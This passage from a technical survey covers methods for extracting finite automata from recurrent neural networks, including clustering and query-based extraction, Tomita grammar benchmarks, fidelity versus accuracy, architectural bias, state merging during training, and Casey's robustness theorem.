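Minimisation starts with two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. It splits a group whenever some letter sends two of its members to different groups, and stops when no group can be split. Here *weak plus* and *strong plus* both go to the accepting group on 0 and to the rejecting group on 1, so they stay together and the automaton again has two states.

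The larger table has no conflicts, but its regions don't satisfy the automaton condition. The point 0.1 lies in *weak plus*, and a 0 moves it to 0.29, which is still in *weak plus*. The table omits this transition because no run from 0.5 passes through 0.1. The omission is harmless here because the two regions are equivalent.

### Settling conflicts by majority

Often a region has several successors for the same letter. The usual remedy, which Wang and colleagues also use, is to keep the most frequent one and delete the others. Suppose we cut the parity network only at 0.95. The region *low* then contains all the negative hidden states as well as 0.5 and 0.905, and the 10,240 transitions divide as follows:

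| Region and letter | Transitions to *low* | Transitions to *high* | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *low*, 0 | 2,816 | 256 | *low* |
| *low*, 1 | 768 | 2,304 | *high* |
| *high*, 0 | 0 | 2,048 | *high* |
| *high*, 1 | 2,048 | 0 | *low* |

The majority vote deletes 1,024 transitions, a tenth of the total, and leaves a machine that stays in the same state on 0 and changes state on 1. But the starting point 0.5 is in *low*, and *low* has to be a rejecting state because most of its hidden states are negative. The machine therefore accepts the strings with an odd number of 1s and classifies every string differently from the network.

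This cut is deliberately bad. K-means with two centres would put the boundary at about −0.04 and get the right answer. But the example shows why the share of deleted transitions is a poor measure of the damage. The deleted transitions all come from the first two steps of a run, which are a small part of the record but which every run must go through.

In larger networks, a conflict often means that there are too few regions. Wang and colleagues describe two clusters whose states move to different regions when the network reads the same letter. If k-means merges these clusters, the merged region appears to behave randomly, although the network is deterministic. They therefore recommend a generous number of clusters, since minimisation can remove surplus states but can't separate clusters that k-means has merged.

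*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) points out why some methods never encounter conflicts. They use breadth-first search, which applies every letter to only one hidden state per region and goes no further when it reaches a region it has already visited. With the cut at 0.95, the search starts at 0.5, in *low*, and reaches 0.905 and −0.905. Both are also in *low*, so the search stops and returns a one-state automaton that accepts everything. It finds no conflict because it never tries a second hidden state from *low*.

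An automaton can also keep all the transitions, with their frequencies as probabilities. In *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared this with the majority rule on 20 networks of 512 hidden units, trained on small formal languages and on film reviews. Automata built by majority gave the same answer as the network on 52% to about 65% of test inputs, compared with 82% to over 95% for the probabilistic automata.

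The majority rule is not the only cause of that gap. The probabilistic automaton takes as input the sequence of clusters that the network passes through, rather than the words of a review, so the network still has to process the text. The learning algorithm of Dong and colleagues can also assign several automaton states to one cluster, depending on what came before it.

### Equal intervals

The oldest way to draw the regions ignores the data. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, and later Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, divided the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals and explored the resulting boxes by breadth-first search. With $N$ units there are $q^N$ boxes:

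| Hidden units | $q = 2$ | $q = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | about $7 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ | about $5 \times 10^{47}$ |

The search creates states only for the boxes it reaches. In the parity network with $q = 3$, the middle interval stays empty and the search ends after four updates. In a large network, however, there can be too many reachable boxes for the search to finish. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried $q = 2$ on networks with at least 50 hidden units. After 1,000 seconds the search was still incomplete and had often created more than 60,000 states. The unfinished automata had missing transitions and could process almost no strings of length 1,000.

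On the strings they could process, these automata often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. Weiss and colleagues suggest the agreement may have been this high simply because there were so many boxes that each hidden state the search explored had its own.

The choice of $q$ matters for small networks too. Omlin and Giles note that their algorithm can extract different automata from the same network. Researchers therefore usually repeat the extraction with several settings and choose among the results by a rule of thumb.

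### Clusters fitted to the data

With k-means, the researcher sets the number of regions directly, so it does not grow with the number of units in the network. With hierarchical clustering, which Cleeremans and colleagues used in 1989, the researcher can choose the number after the tree is built. Cutting the tree lower splits existing groups and leaves the other boundaries unchanged. Running k-means again with one more centre can move every boundary, so a conflict that disappears in one place may reappear in another.

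Wang and colleagues judged the number of clusters by the silhouette coefficient, which compares distances within clusters to distances between them. Separation was poor and erratic below six clusters and changed little above that. Neither the coefficient nor k-means uses the transitions between hidden states.

### Splitting regions by their behaviour

CrySSMEx (Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), which Jacobsson published in 2006, uses conflicts to redraw the regions. It starts with a single region and counts the transitions. It then looks for conflicts, meaning regions whose hidden states produce different outputs or move to different regions on the same letter. It labels each hidden state in such a region with its output or its next region, and splits the region to separate the labels. Next it merges regions that behave the same on every recorded continuation. It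 repeats the counting, splitting and merging until every transition has a single outcome.

One split is enough for the parity network, because separating the accepted hidden states from the rejected ones also separates the positive values from the negative ones.

Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in an artificial language of 30 words. After the first split, the automaton had one region for hidden states that follow a noun, whether singular or plural. From there, the word "that" led to one region in 75% of cases and to another in 25%, one predicting singular verbs and the other plural verbs. A majority vote would have deleted the rarer transition, and the automaton would have predicted the same kind of verb after every noun.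 CrySSMEx split the region instead, and the next automaton distinguished singular from plural nouns.

CrySSMEx needed 38 rounds to remove all the conflicts. Jacobsson and colleagues found the later machines more accurate but very difficult to read. The algorithm doesn't account for how often a transition occurs, so a single observation can force a split, and many of the final regions were based on little data.

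Missing data cause a different problem, because nothing distinguishes a region with no recorded successors from any other region with the same output. Such a region may be compatible with two regions that are known to differ from each other. Jacobsson and colleagues merged all three. This worked in their experiment, but they warn that it can collapse the whole machine into one state.

### Refining only when a counterexample demands it

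Weiss and colleagues build the automaton from the network's answers and use regions only to check it. Their method builds on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether given strings are accepted and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher must supply a string on which it fails.

L\* keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are endings. It treats two beginnings as the same state if their answers match for every ending in the table. This is Myhill–Nerode equivalence restricted to the endings tried so far.

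Running the network on a string shows whether it accepts that string, but this can't confirm that a whole automaton is correct, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore use breadth-first search to build a second automaton from a coarse partition of the hidden states, and compare it with the candidate automaton from L\*.

Suppose the strings $u$ and $v$ lead to the same region but to different states of the proposal. Some ending $s$ must separate those two states, so the proposal accepts one of $us$ and $vs$ and rejects the other. The method runs the network on $us$ and $vs$. If the network classifies either string differently from the proposal, the method gives that string to L\* as a counterexample. Otherwise the network also accepts one and rejects the other, so the method splits the region that $u$ and $v$ both lead to.

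For the parity network, L\* proposes the correct two-state machine after trying a few short strings. The partition still has only one region, so it groups the empty string with the string 1, while the proposed machine puts them in different states. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so the two strings do belong in different states, and splitting the region once resolves the disagreement.

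Each state of the final automaton thus reflects a real difference between the network's answers. The stopping rule is less reliable, because the two automata can agree and still both differ from the network. In one of 54 runs on randomly generated languages, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. In 36 of the runs, it recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on.

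The method returns the automaton from L\*. Weiss and colleagues found that the automaton built from the regions was often less accurate. A correct result is therefore strong evidence about the network's behaviour but rather weak evidence about whether its hidden states fall into stable regions.

Later work by William Merrill and Nikolaos Tsilivis starts with a separate state for every prefix and merges states instead of splitting regions. Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, extended the query method to networks whose output is a real number. Their automata have numerical weights on the transitions and ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks.

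### The Tomita grammars

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from Masaru Tomita's seven small languages over the letters 0 and 1, proposed in 1982. The state counts below include a rejecting state with no way out when the language needs one.

| Grammar | Accepted strings | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 |
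| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these may be missing) | 5 |

Early experiments used second-order networks, which multiply each hidden activation by each input, so that every letter has its own weight matrix. The parity network above is a one-unit example with the weights 3 and −3. In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (1991), Watrous and Kuhn trained such networks to classify strings of any length correctly and showed how to extract an automaton from one. Networks were small at the time. Omlin and Giles, for example, demonstrated their method on a network with eight hidden units.

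In 2017 Wang and colleagues tested second-order networks more systematically, partly in response to John Kolen's objection that extraction is sensitive to the initial hidden state. For each grammar they trained ten networks with random initial hidden states and ran k-means with every $k$ from 3 to 15. This gave 130 extractions per grammar. The share that classified every test string correctly ranged from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1 and averaged 75%. Grammar 3 needs five states, so its 20 runs with $k = 3$ or $k = 4$ could not succeed.

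The choice of training strings also affected the automata. All the strings had at least three letters, and the automata for grammars 3, 4 and 7 had extra states that encoded this minimum length, which is not part of any of these grammars. The automaton had six states instead of five for grammar 3, five instead of four for grammar 4, and seven instead of five for grammar 7.

The type of network also mattered. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared five types with roughly equal numbers of parameters. For grammars 5 and 6, k-means yielded correct automata from second-order networks and from a related type that also multiplies hidden activations by inputs, but not from simple recurrent networks, LSTMs or GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM).

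In the same year, Weiss and colleagues extracted the correct automaton for all seven grammars from two-layer GRUs with 100 hidden units, in under two seconds each. Their networks and training were different, so the contrast with k-means could have come from the networks rather than the extraction method. Marzouk removed that doubt by applying equal intervals, k-means and the query method to the same networks, with 50, 100 or 150 hidden units. The query method was the fastest and most accurate and recovered the exact automaton most often, while equal intervals did poorly.

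The Tomita grammars are very easy by current standards. Weiss and colleagues also tested GRUs with 100 hidden units on random languages with ten states and three letters. They obtained automata of 10 or 11 states that agreed with the networks on at least 99.9% of strings, even at length 1,000. Balanced parentheses were harder. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that roughly followed the nesting to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings. The query method reached depth 8 within its 400-second time limit.

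### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test strings that an extracted automaton classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the network. A high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other. If we want to know what the network computes, fidelity is the relevant measure, and the automaton should reproduce the network's mistakes.

One of the LSTMs that Dong and colleagues trained never learned grammar 5 properly and classified only 74.5% of test strings correctly. The query method extracted an automaton from it with 97.6% fidelity to the network and 74.5% accuracy on the task, so the automaton describes the network well even though it performs the task poorly.

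The reverse happened in the 2018 experiments of Wang and colleagues, who deliberately mislabelled four training strings. One network still reached an accuracy of 99% on grammar 7, but the automaton extracted from it with $k = 20$ agreed with the network on only 40% of strings. Since there are only two possible answers, the automaton was wrong whenever it disagreed with a correct answer from the network, so its accuracy can't have been above 41%.

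An incorrect automaton can outscore the network it was extracted from when most of the test strings are ones the grammar rejects. In 2017 Wang and colleagues trained networks with nine hidden units to perfect test accuracy on grammars 3 and 4 and extracted incorrect automata, which scored 93% and 98%. On strings of 20 to 200 letters, the networks made more errors as length increased, while the automata made fewer. Wang and colleagues point out that the grammars reject most long strings, and that the incorrect automata reject most of them too. Grammar 4 accepts only strings that avoid 000, which is about one in 17 million strings of length 200, so a machine that rejects everything would score almost 100% on a random sample of them.

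A network can also be highly accurate without having learned the intended rule. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Using the query method, they found within seconds that it also accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign, so an automaton that captured the intended rule would have described this network incorrectly.

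Marzouk recommends also reporting the number of states and testing on strings longer than those used for extraction, because an automaton with enough states can memorise the network's answers.

### Automata from robot policies

*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends automaton extraction from strings of letters to robots, building state machines from recorded robot movements. The recordings come from human demonstrations or from a trained policy, a program that chooses the robot's next movement from camera images and joint positions.

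The method first clusters the observations to get a finite input alphabet. A recurrent network then compresses the history of symbols and movements into a hidden state, and a modified version of L\* groups similar hidden states into the nodes of an automaton. No teacher is available to answer new queries, so the algorithm looks up similar moments in the recordings. Many combinations of node and symbol never occur in these recordings. When a node has several successors for one symbol, the automaton keeps them all with their frequencies and, during operation, uses the robot's next observation to choose among them.

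Each transition also stores the average recorded movement, and another neural network adds a correction to it. On a simulated task of stacking two cubes, the combined controller succeeded in 98.8% of trials, compared with 98.3% for the original policy that Pan and colleagues extracted the machine from. On a benchmark with five subtasks in a fixed order, it completed the whole sequence in 96.8% of trials, compared with 90.6% for the original policy.

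These success rates are for the machine and the correcting network together, so they do not measure the machine's fidelity. In the most successful controller for inserting a peg, the stored movements were only a coarse guide, and the correcting network provided the precision.

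## Where clusters of hidden states come from

Training sometimes causes a network's hidden states to fall into clusters, but the hidden states of an untrained network with random weights usually form clusters too, and these can yield an automaton without conflicts. The presence of clusters is therefore weak evidence of learning. To tell what the network has learned, we have to look at which histories the clusters group together.

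### Two maps that shrink distances to a third

Take a network with one hidden unit, whose state $h$ lies between 0 and 1, and two letters with the maps

$F_0(h) = h/3, \qquad F_1(h) = h/3 + 2/3$

Reading a 0 squeezes the whole interval into its lowest third, and reading a 1 squeezes it into its highest third. Suppose two runs are in the states $h$ and $h'$ and then read the same letter. Both states divide by three and shift by the same amount, so the distance between them falls to a third. After $n$ shared letters it is $3^{-n}$ times what it was before. It cannot have exceeded the size $D$ of the state space to begin with, so

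$|h_t - h'_t| \le 3^{-n} D$

Here $D = 1$. If two runs agree on their last five letters, their hidden states are within 1/243 of each other, or about 0.004, even if one run is six letters long and the other a million.

The states are also separated from one another by gaps:

| Last two letters | Hidden state lies between |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 and 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.222 and 0.333 |
| 01 | 0.667 and 0.778 |
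| 11 | 0.889 and 1 |

Each of these four groups splits into two smaller ones according to the third-last letter, and so on without end, so there is no natural number of clusters. The optimal k-means clustering groups the states by their last letter if $k = 2$, their last two letters if $k = 4$, and their last three if $k = 8$.

We can extract an automaton from this network by using the four groups as regions. The last two letters and the next letter determine the new last two letters, so the automaton condition holds for every hidden state in the four intervals, even though the network is untrained.

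### When a real network contracts

Tiňo and Hammer's *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* gives conditions under which a larger network behaves like this example. Let $\alpha$ be the largest factor by which the recurrent weight matrix stretches any vector, and let $\ell$ be the steepest slope of the activation function. Each letter's map multiplies distances by at most $\alpha\ell$, so it is a contraction if $\alpha\ell < 1$. The logistic function, which sends every number into the range from 0 to 1, has a slope of at most 1/4, so with this function the maps are contractions for any $\alpha$ below 4. Training usually starts from small random weights, so the maps of most networks are contractions at the start.

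Contraction guarantees only that histories with the same recent letters lead to nearby hidden states. The clusters are separated by gaps if the vectors that any two letters add to the units' inputs differ by more than $\alpha$ times the diameter of the state space. Otherwise, the images of two letters may overlap and the clusters may blur.

Tiňo and Hammer also show that the clusters form a fractal whose dimension depends on the input. In the example above, the dimension is $\log 2 / \log 3 \approx 0.63$ if every string can occur. If the input never contains two 1s in a row, the number of possible strings grows by a factor of only 1.618 per letter, and the dimension drops to 0.44. The arrangement of hidden states in an untrained network can thus reflect the grammar of its input, because the grammar limits which recent histories occur.

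In 1999, Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater gave the name "architectural bias" to this kind of structure that exists before training. Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, compared such networks to definite memory machines, which are automata whose state depends only on the last $n$ letters, for some fixed $n$. They proved that a definite memory machine can approximate any contracting network as closely as we like, on inputs of any length, and that a contracting network can simulate any definite memory machine.

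Neither can compute parity for strings of all lengths. A 1 followed by $n$ zeros has odd parity and a 0 followed by $n$ zeros has even parity, but in the example their hidden states are at most $3^{-n}$ apart, so a continuous readout gives almost the same output for both once $n$ is large. To learn parity, a network has to stop contracting somewhere. The steeper one-unit parity network, for instance, almost triples small distances near 0.

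Training does not always remove the bias toward recent inputs. *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs* (2021) proves that, for recurrent networks without a nonlinear activation function and in the limit of infinitely many hidden units, gradient descent learns only models that rely on short recent contexts.

### Kolen's random network

Kolen (1994) challenged the usual reading of clusters most directly, in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*. He gave a network with two hidden units random weights and did not train it. He then ran it on all strings of up to eight letters from the Reber grammar, which Cleeremans and colleagues had used, and clustered the hidden states.

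The states formed clear groups according to the last two letters, which in this grammar determine the current node. For example, an S after a T or another S leads to one node, and an S after an X leads to a different one. Each small cluster therefore belonged to a single node of a grammar the network had never learned. With the recurrent weights Kolen printed, each letter's map reduces distances to at most 27% of their previous size, so two strings with the same last two letters produce states within about 0.11 of each other in a square of side 1.

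Kolen repeated the analysis with a type of network in which each letter has its own recurrent weight matrix, and found the same hierarchy of clusters. He concluded that this clustering, the most cited discovery about training recurrent networks, is present without training. He suggested that training could leave the hidden states almost unchanged and only fit a readout that gives each cluster the right label.

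Contraction explains the small clusters better than the large ones. Kolen's tree groups strings by their last letter first, so it puts strings ending in XX near those ending in TX, which lead to a different node of the grammar, and far from those ending in PT, which lead to the same node. In the trained network of Cleeremans and colleagues, the large branches matched the nodes, which suggests that training had brought together states with different last letters. Contraction explains the finer sorting by path within each branch.

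Their experiment with a length limit is harder to explain by contraction. The trained network distinguished TSSXXV from TSSSXXV. These strings share their last five letters, so a strongly contracting network would place them at almost the same point.

### How well untrained clusters predict

In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková tested how well clusters of an untrained network's hidden states predict the next symbol. They ran networks with 16 hidden units and random weights on a training sequence, clustered the hidden states with k-means, and counted which symbols followed each cluster. They then ran the networks on a test sequence, found the cluster centre nearest to the hidden state at each step, and predicted the next symbol from that cluster's counts. They did the same with trained networks.

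One sequence came from the fluctuations of a chaotic laser, coded with four symbols. The other consisted of nested strings in which every 1 has a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, like two kinds of brackets. Each score in the table is the average surprise per symbol, which is 0 for a perfect predictor and 1 for a predictor that gives all four symbols equal probability.

| Predictor | Laser | Nested strings |
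|---|---|---|
| Markov model with contexts of variable length | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Clusters from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Clusters from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |

For the laser, the untrained clusters were nearly as good as the trained ones, so anyone who looked only at the trained network would have credited training with structure that was mostly there from the start. Training made a much larger difference for the nested strings, where the right prediction can depend on a symbol arbitrarily far back. The best possible score on the nested strings is about 0.48.

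Untrained networks do well on the laser data for the same reason that Markov models do. K-means puts more centres where hidden states are dense, and in a contracting network these dense areas hold the states produced by the many histories that share a long ending. The clusters therefore distinguish more past letters in common contexts than in rare ones. Tiňo and colleagues recommend comparing every trained network with a Markov model and with its untrained version. The advice also applies to transformers, since *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) recovered the transitions of an easy source about equally well from trained and untrained transformers.

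Counting clusters is a poor substitute for this comparison. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) reports more distinct hidden states in a trained recurrent network than in an untrained one, but warns that using too many clusters could make the trained network appear to have more recurring patterns than it does.

### How states merge in the parity network

Training can also create new clusters. Van Rossem and Saxe followed this process in their 100-unit parity network, whose training strings had at most 10 letters. The network started from small random weights and learned by plain gradient descent, without added noise or a penalty on large weights. After each pass through the training strings, they extracted an automaton from the network, giving two strings the same state if the distance between their hidden vectors was less than 1% of the hidden states' standard deviation.

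At first the automaton had few states, because small weights kept the hidden vectors close together. As the network learned the training strings, the automaton grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every string. By then the network had in effect memorised about 2,000 answers, and its error on longer strings had not improved. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once every transition led to an existing state, the automaton was finite, and the error on longer strings fell suddenly for all lengths at once.

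The tree has no transitions out of its last layer, so an eleventh letter takes the network to a state it did not reach in training. In the merged automaton, the eleventh letter and every later one lead back to states that the training strings have already reached. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes a matching explanation of failure on long inputs. Under its unexplored states hypothesis, recurrent models fail when training has covered only some of the hidden states that such inputs can produce. Training the models for 100 more steps with varied initial hidden states was enough to make them work on sequences of 32,000 elements.

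### Why gradient descent merges them

Two hidden vectors in a 100-dimensional space are unlikely to merge by chance. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the mergers by continuity. Suppose two strings should produce the same output, but the network produces it only for the first. Because the readout is continuous, moving the second hidden vector towards the first also moves its output towards the correct one. Gradient descent can therefore bring the two vectors together, since this reduces the error.

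To make this precise, they model two nearby hidden vectors that training can move freely, along with a freely adjustable, roughly linear map from these vectors to the output after each possible continuation. Let $d_0$ be the initial distance between the vectors, $e_0^2$ the average squared difference between their initial outputs, and $T$ the average squared difference between the correct outputs. All averages are over the continuations in the training data. The final distance $d_\infty$ satisfies

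$d_\infty^2 = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + cT}, \qquad A = d_0^2 - \frac{c\, e_0^2}{d_0^2}$

The constant $c$ is positive and grows with the number of continuations. If the correct outputs differ after at least one continuation, $T$ is positive, the square root is larger than $|A|/2$, and the vectors stay apart. If the correct outputs always agree, $T = 0$, the square root equals $|A|/2$, and the final distance is zero when $A$ is negative, that is, when the vectors start close together but the network's outputs for them differ a lot.

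The condition $T = 0$ is Myhill–Nerode equivalence, limited to the continuations in the training data. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors merged, and the two vectors in every pair had the same future outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe found that the average distance between hidden vectors never decreased during training, so a general shrinking of the hidden states does not explain why these pairs fell below the fixed threshold.

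The condition on $A$ connects the mergers with architectural bias. In a network with small initial weights, each step shrinks distances, so van Rossem and Saxe estimate that long strings start close together and merge most easily. The estimate is rough because two long strings with different last letters need not start close together. But they used it to predict correctly that mergers would occur only above a certain string length, which is why the final automaton kept surplus states for short strings. They also used it to predict that mergers need small initial weights and enough training strings. When van Rossem and Saxe varied both, accuracy on strings of 100 letters jumped from chance to perfect at a sharp boundary.

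A second version of the model explains why the automaton first grows into a tree, which the simple model does not. This version lets the two hidden vectors change at different speeds during training. The hidden vector of a longer string has passed through the recurrent map more often, so a change in the weights moves it further. The two vectors can therefore move apart before they merge, and in the experiment this happened more often when the strings differed greatly in length.

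Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh units and with tasks defined by random automata of up to seven states. Their theory models pairs of hidden vectors in isolation and does not account for all hidden vectors depending on the same weights. It also does not cover other causes of merging, such as noise during training, which *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) used to obtain clusters that act as automaton states.

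### Compression after the task is learned

Three years earlier, *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) had found signs of merging with an extraction method that itself merges states. The method starts with a prefix tree, which has one state for each prefix of the sample strings, and labels each state with the network's answer. It then merges two states if they have the same label and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. The merged state keeps the transitions of both.

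For parity, strings of two letters are enough to build the automaton. Their prefix tree has seven states, one each for the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. In a network whose hidden vectors depend only on parity, the empty string, 0, 00 and 11 merge into one state, and 1, 01 and 10 into another. The transition from the empty string to 0 becomes a loop, so the automaton can process strings of any length.

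Merrill and Tsilivis tried the method on simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units, trained on the Tomita grammars. With 300 sample strings, they recovered the smallest correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6 in every run, and for grammar 7 in three runs out of five. The result depends on how similar two vectors must be for their states to be merged. When they loosened this threshold too far for grammar 2, the method merged states that accept different continuations and returned an automaton that accepted only the empty string.

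The networks reached perfect accuracy on held-out strings within one or two passes through the training data, but Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more. For grammar 6, extracting a correct automaton then took far fewer sample strings than it had after two passes. For grammars 1 to 6, but not grammar 7, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall with further training, despite some sharp temporary rises. Two networks with the same perfect accuracy can therefore differ in how easily we can extract an automaton from their hidden states.

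Merrill and Tsilivis tentatively attribute this compression to growing weights. As the weights grow, tanh units approach −1 or 1, and a network whose units take only those two values has finitely many hidden states. Van Rossem and Saxe's mechanism doesn't need such limits, since their main network used units with no upper bound. The parity network's states merged as it became able to handle longer strings, while the Tomita networks continued to compress after they could already do so.

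### Recent past or possible futures

Contraction groups histories by their recent past, while merging groups them by their possible futures. For example, contraction puts 00000 and 10000 together because they share their last four letters, but a network that has learned parity must keep them apart because only 10000 has an odd number of 1s. Contraction separates 10000 and 00001 because they end differently, but merging puts them together because they have the same parity.

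The distances below compare the untrained example with the steeper one-unit parity network, both started at 0.5:

| Strings | Parity | Distance in the contracting network | Distance in the parity network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 and 10000 | different | 0.008 | 1.99 |
| 10000 and 00001 | same | 0.66 | 0 |

We can apply this test to another network by comparing pairs of histories that have the same ending but different futures with pairs that have different endings but the same future. We measure the distance between the hidden states in each pair before and after training. If training has merged states by their futures, the pairs with the same future should move closer together relative to the other pairs.

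The test is less clear for some tasks, such as the Reber grammar. There, the last two letters of a history determine the future, so only pairs of histories that differ in those letters are informative. Parity gives a clean test because no fixed number of recent letters determines the answer.

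## Why some regions stay stable over long inputs

A network can group short strings correctly by their futures and still lose the grouping on longer ones. In *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks*, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth noticed that the hidden states of second-order networks formed clusters that worked as automaton states but became unstable as the test strings grew longer.

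Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed the stability of these regions in a network with two recurrent units, trained to imitate an automaton with four states, A to D. The letter b moves the automaton one state forward until it reaches D, and the letter a leaves it where it is. The training strings for the second rule had at most five a's in a row, and the network learned them perfectly. It still answered correctly after one b and eight a's, and after two b's and ten a's. With more a's, the hidden state drifted from the region for B towards the region for D, and from the region for C towards the region for A.

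Under repeated a's, this network has only two attracting points, one for A and one for D. The regions for B and C lie near the border between the sets of hidden states that end up at each point. Hidden states there take more steps to leave than any training string contained. Clustering the hidden states from short strings could therefore produce the correct four-state automaton, even though the network stops following it on long enough strings. A network with three recurrent units, trained on the same task, developed an attracting point for each of the four states and did not have this problem.

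### One error in two parity networks

Two one-unit networks show the difference. The first represents even parity as 1 and odd parity as −1. It changes $h$ to $-h$ when the input is 1 and leaves it unchanged when the input is 0. The second is the steeper parity network from before, which applies $\tanh(-3h)$ when the input is 1 and $\tanh(3h)$ when the input is 0. Its states settle near ±0.995.

Both compute parity perfectly if nothing disturbs them. Now suppose that something moves the hidden state 0.1 towards zero, and that the network then reads a run of 1s:

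| 1s read since the error | Error under $-h$ | Error under $\tanh(-3h)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.000004 |

Each update multiplies a small error by the slope of the map. The map $-h$ has slope $-1$ everywhere, so the error never changes size. The slope of $\tanh(-3h)$ is about $-0.03$ at $\pm 0.995$, so an error there nearly vanishes within a few steps.

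Errors that recur do more damage. If every update also adds 0.01 to the hidden state, an input of a hundred 0s moves the first network's state from −1 to 0, after which the network gives the wrong answer. The second network's state settles about 0.01 away from its usual value and stays there. On a run of 1s, even the first network would keep working, because each 1 reverses the sign of the accumulated error and the additions cancel in pairs. Parity is unusual in cancelling errors this way.

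### Casey's theorem

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network which robustly performs a finite-state computation must have stable, disjoint regions that correspond to the states of the smallest automaton for the task. Robustly means that the network gives the right answer on every string even if noise moves the hidden state by up to some fixed distance $\varepsilon$ after each update. Each region is closed, so it includes its boundary, and has an interior, so a small ball fits inside it. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, we can define a state's region as all the hidden states from which the network gives the same outputs as the automaton started in that state.

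The automaton condition showed that a network behaves as an automaton if it has regions that map into one another. Casey's theorem gives the converse for networks that tolerate noise: if such a network behaves as an automaton, it has regions of this kind. The theorem does not imply that each region forms a single cluster, and a region may well contain several.

The steeper parity network satisfies the theorem with a wide margin. If noise can move its hidden state by up to 0.43 after each update, the regions $h \ge 0.38$ and $h \le -0.38$ are stable. From any point in the first region, a 0 leads to at least 0.81, and the noise can't bring that below 0.38. A 1 leads into the other region in the same way. Without noise, a boundary at 0 was good enough, but with noise the regions need a gap between them, because a slight push can move a hidden state of 0.01 across the boundary. The network that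 uses $-h$ has no such regions, however small the noise, because repeated pushes in one direction add up.

According to Tiňo and colleagues, Casey showed that if the automaton has a loop, where a letter leaves a state unchanged, a robust network's map for that letter must have an attractor. The two-unit network in the four-state example had no attractors for B and C, so it could not have been robust.

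Disjoint closed regions in a bounded space are a positive distance apart, so small enough boxes never touch two of them. Casey concluded that the equal-interval extraction method of Giles and colleagues can separate the regions of a robust network with finitely many boxes. In a large network, that number may still be too large to be practical.

### The noise corollary and its correction

The 1996 paper also claimed, as a corollary, that a recurrent network with noise in its hidden state can perform only finite-state computations. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found that the proof was wrong. It relied on the claim that a closed, bounded set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interior. The interval from 0 to 1 is a counterexample, since it contains the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6, and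 so on without end. Maass and Orponen also objected that the corollary relied on the proof of a theorem that assumes the language is regular, which the corollary was supposed to establish.

Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, agreed that the proof was incorrect. The corollary had relied on the original theorem's proof, which was more general than the theorem's statement. The correction states the theorem in the generality that the corollary needs and then proves the corollary correctly, so the conclusion still holds.

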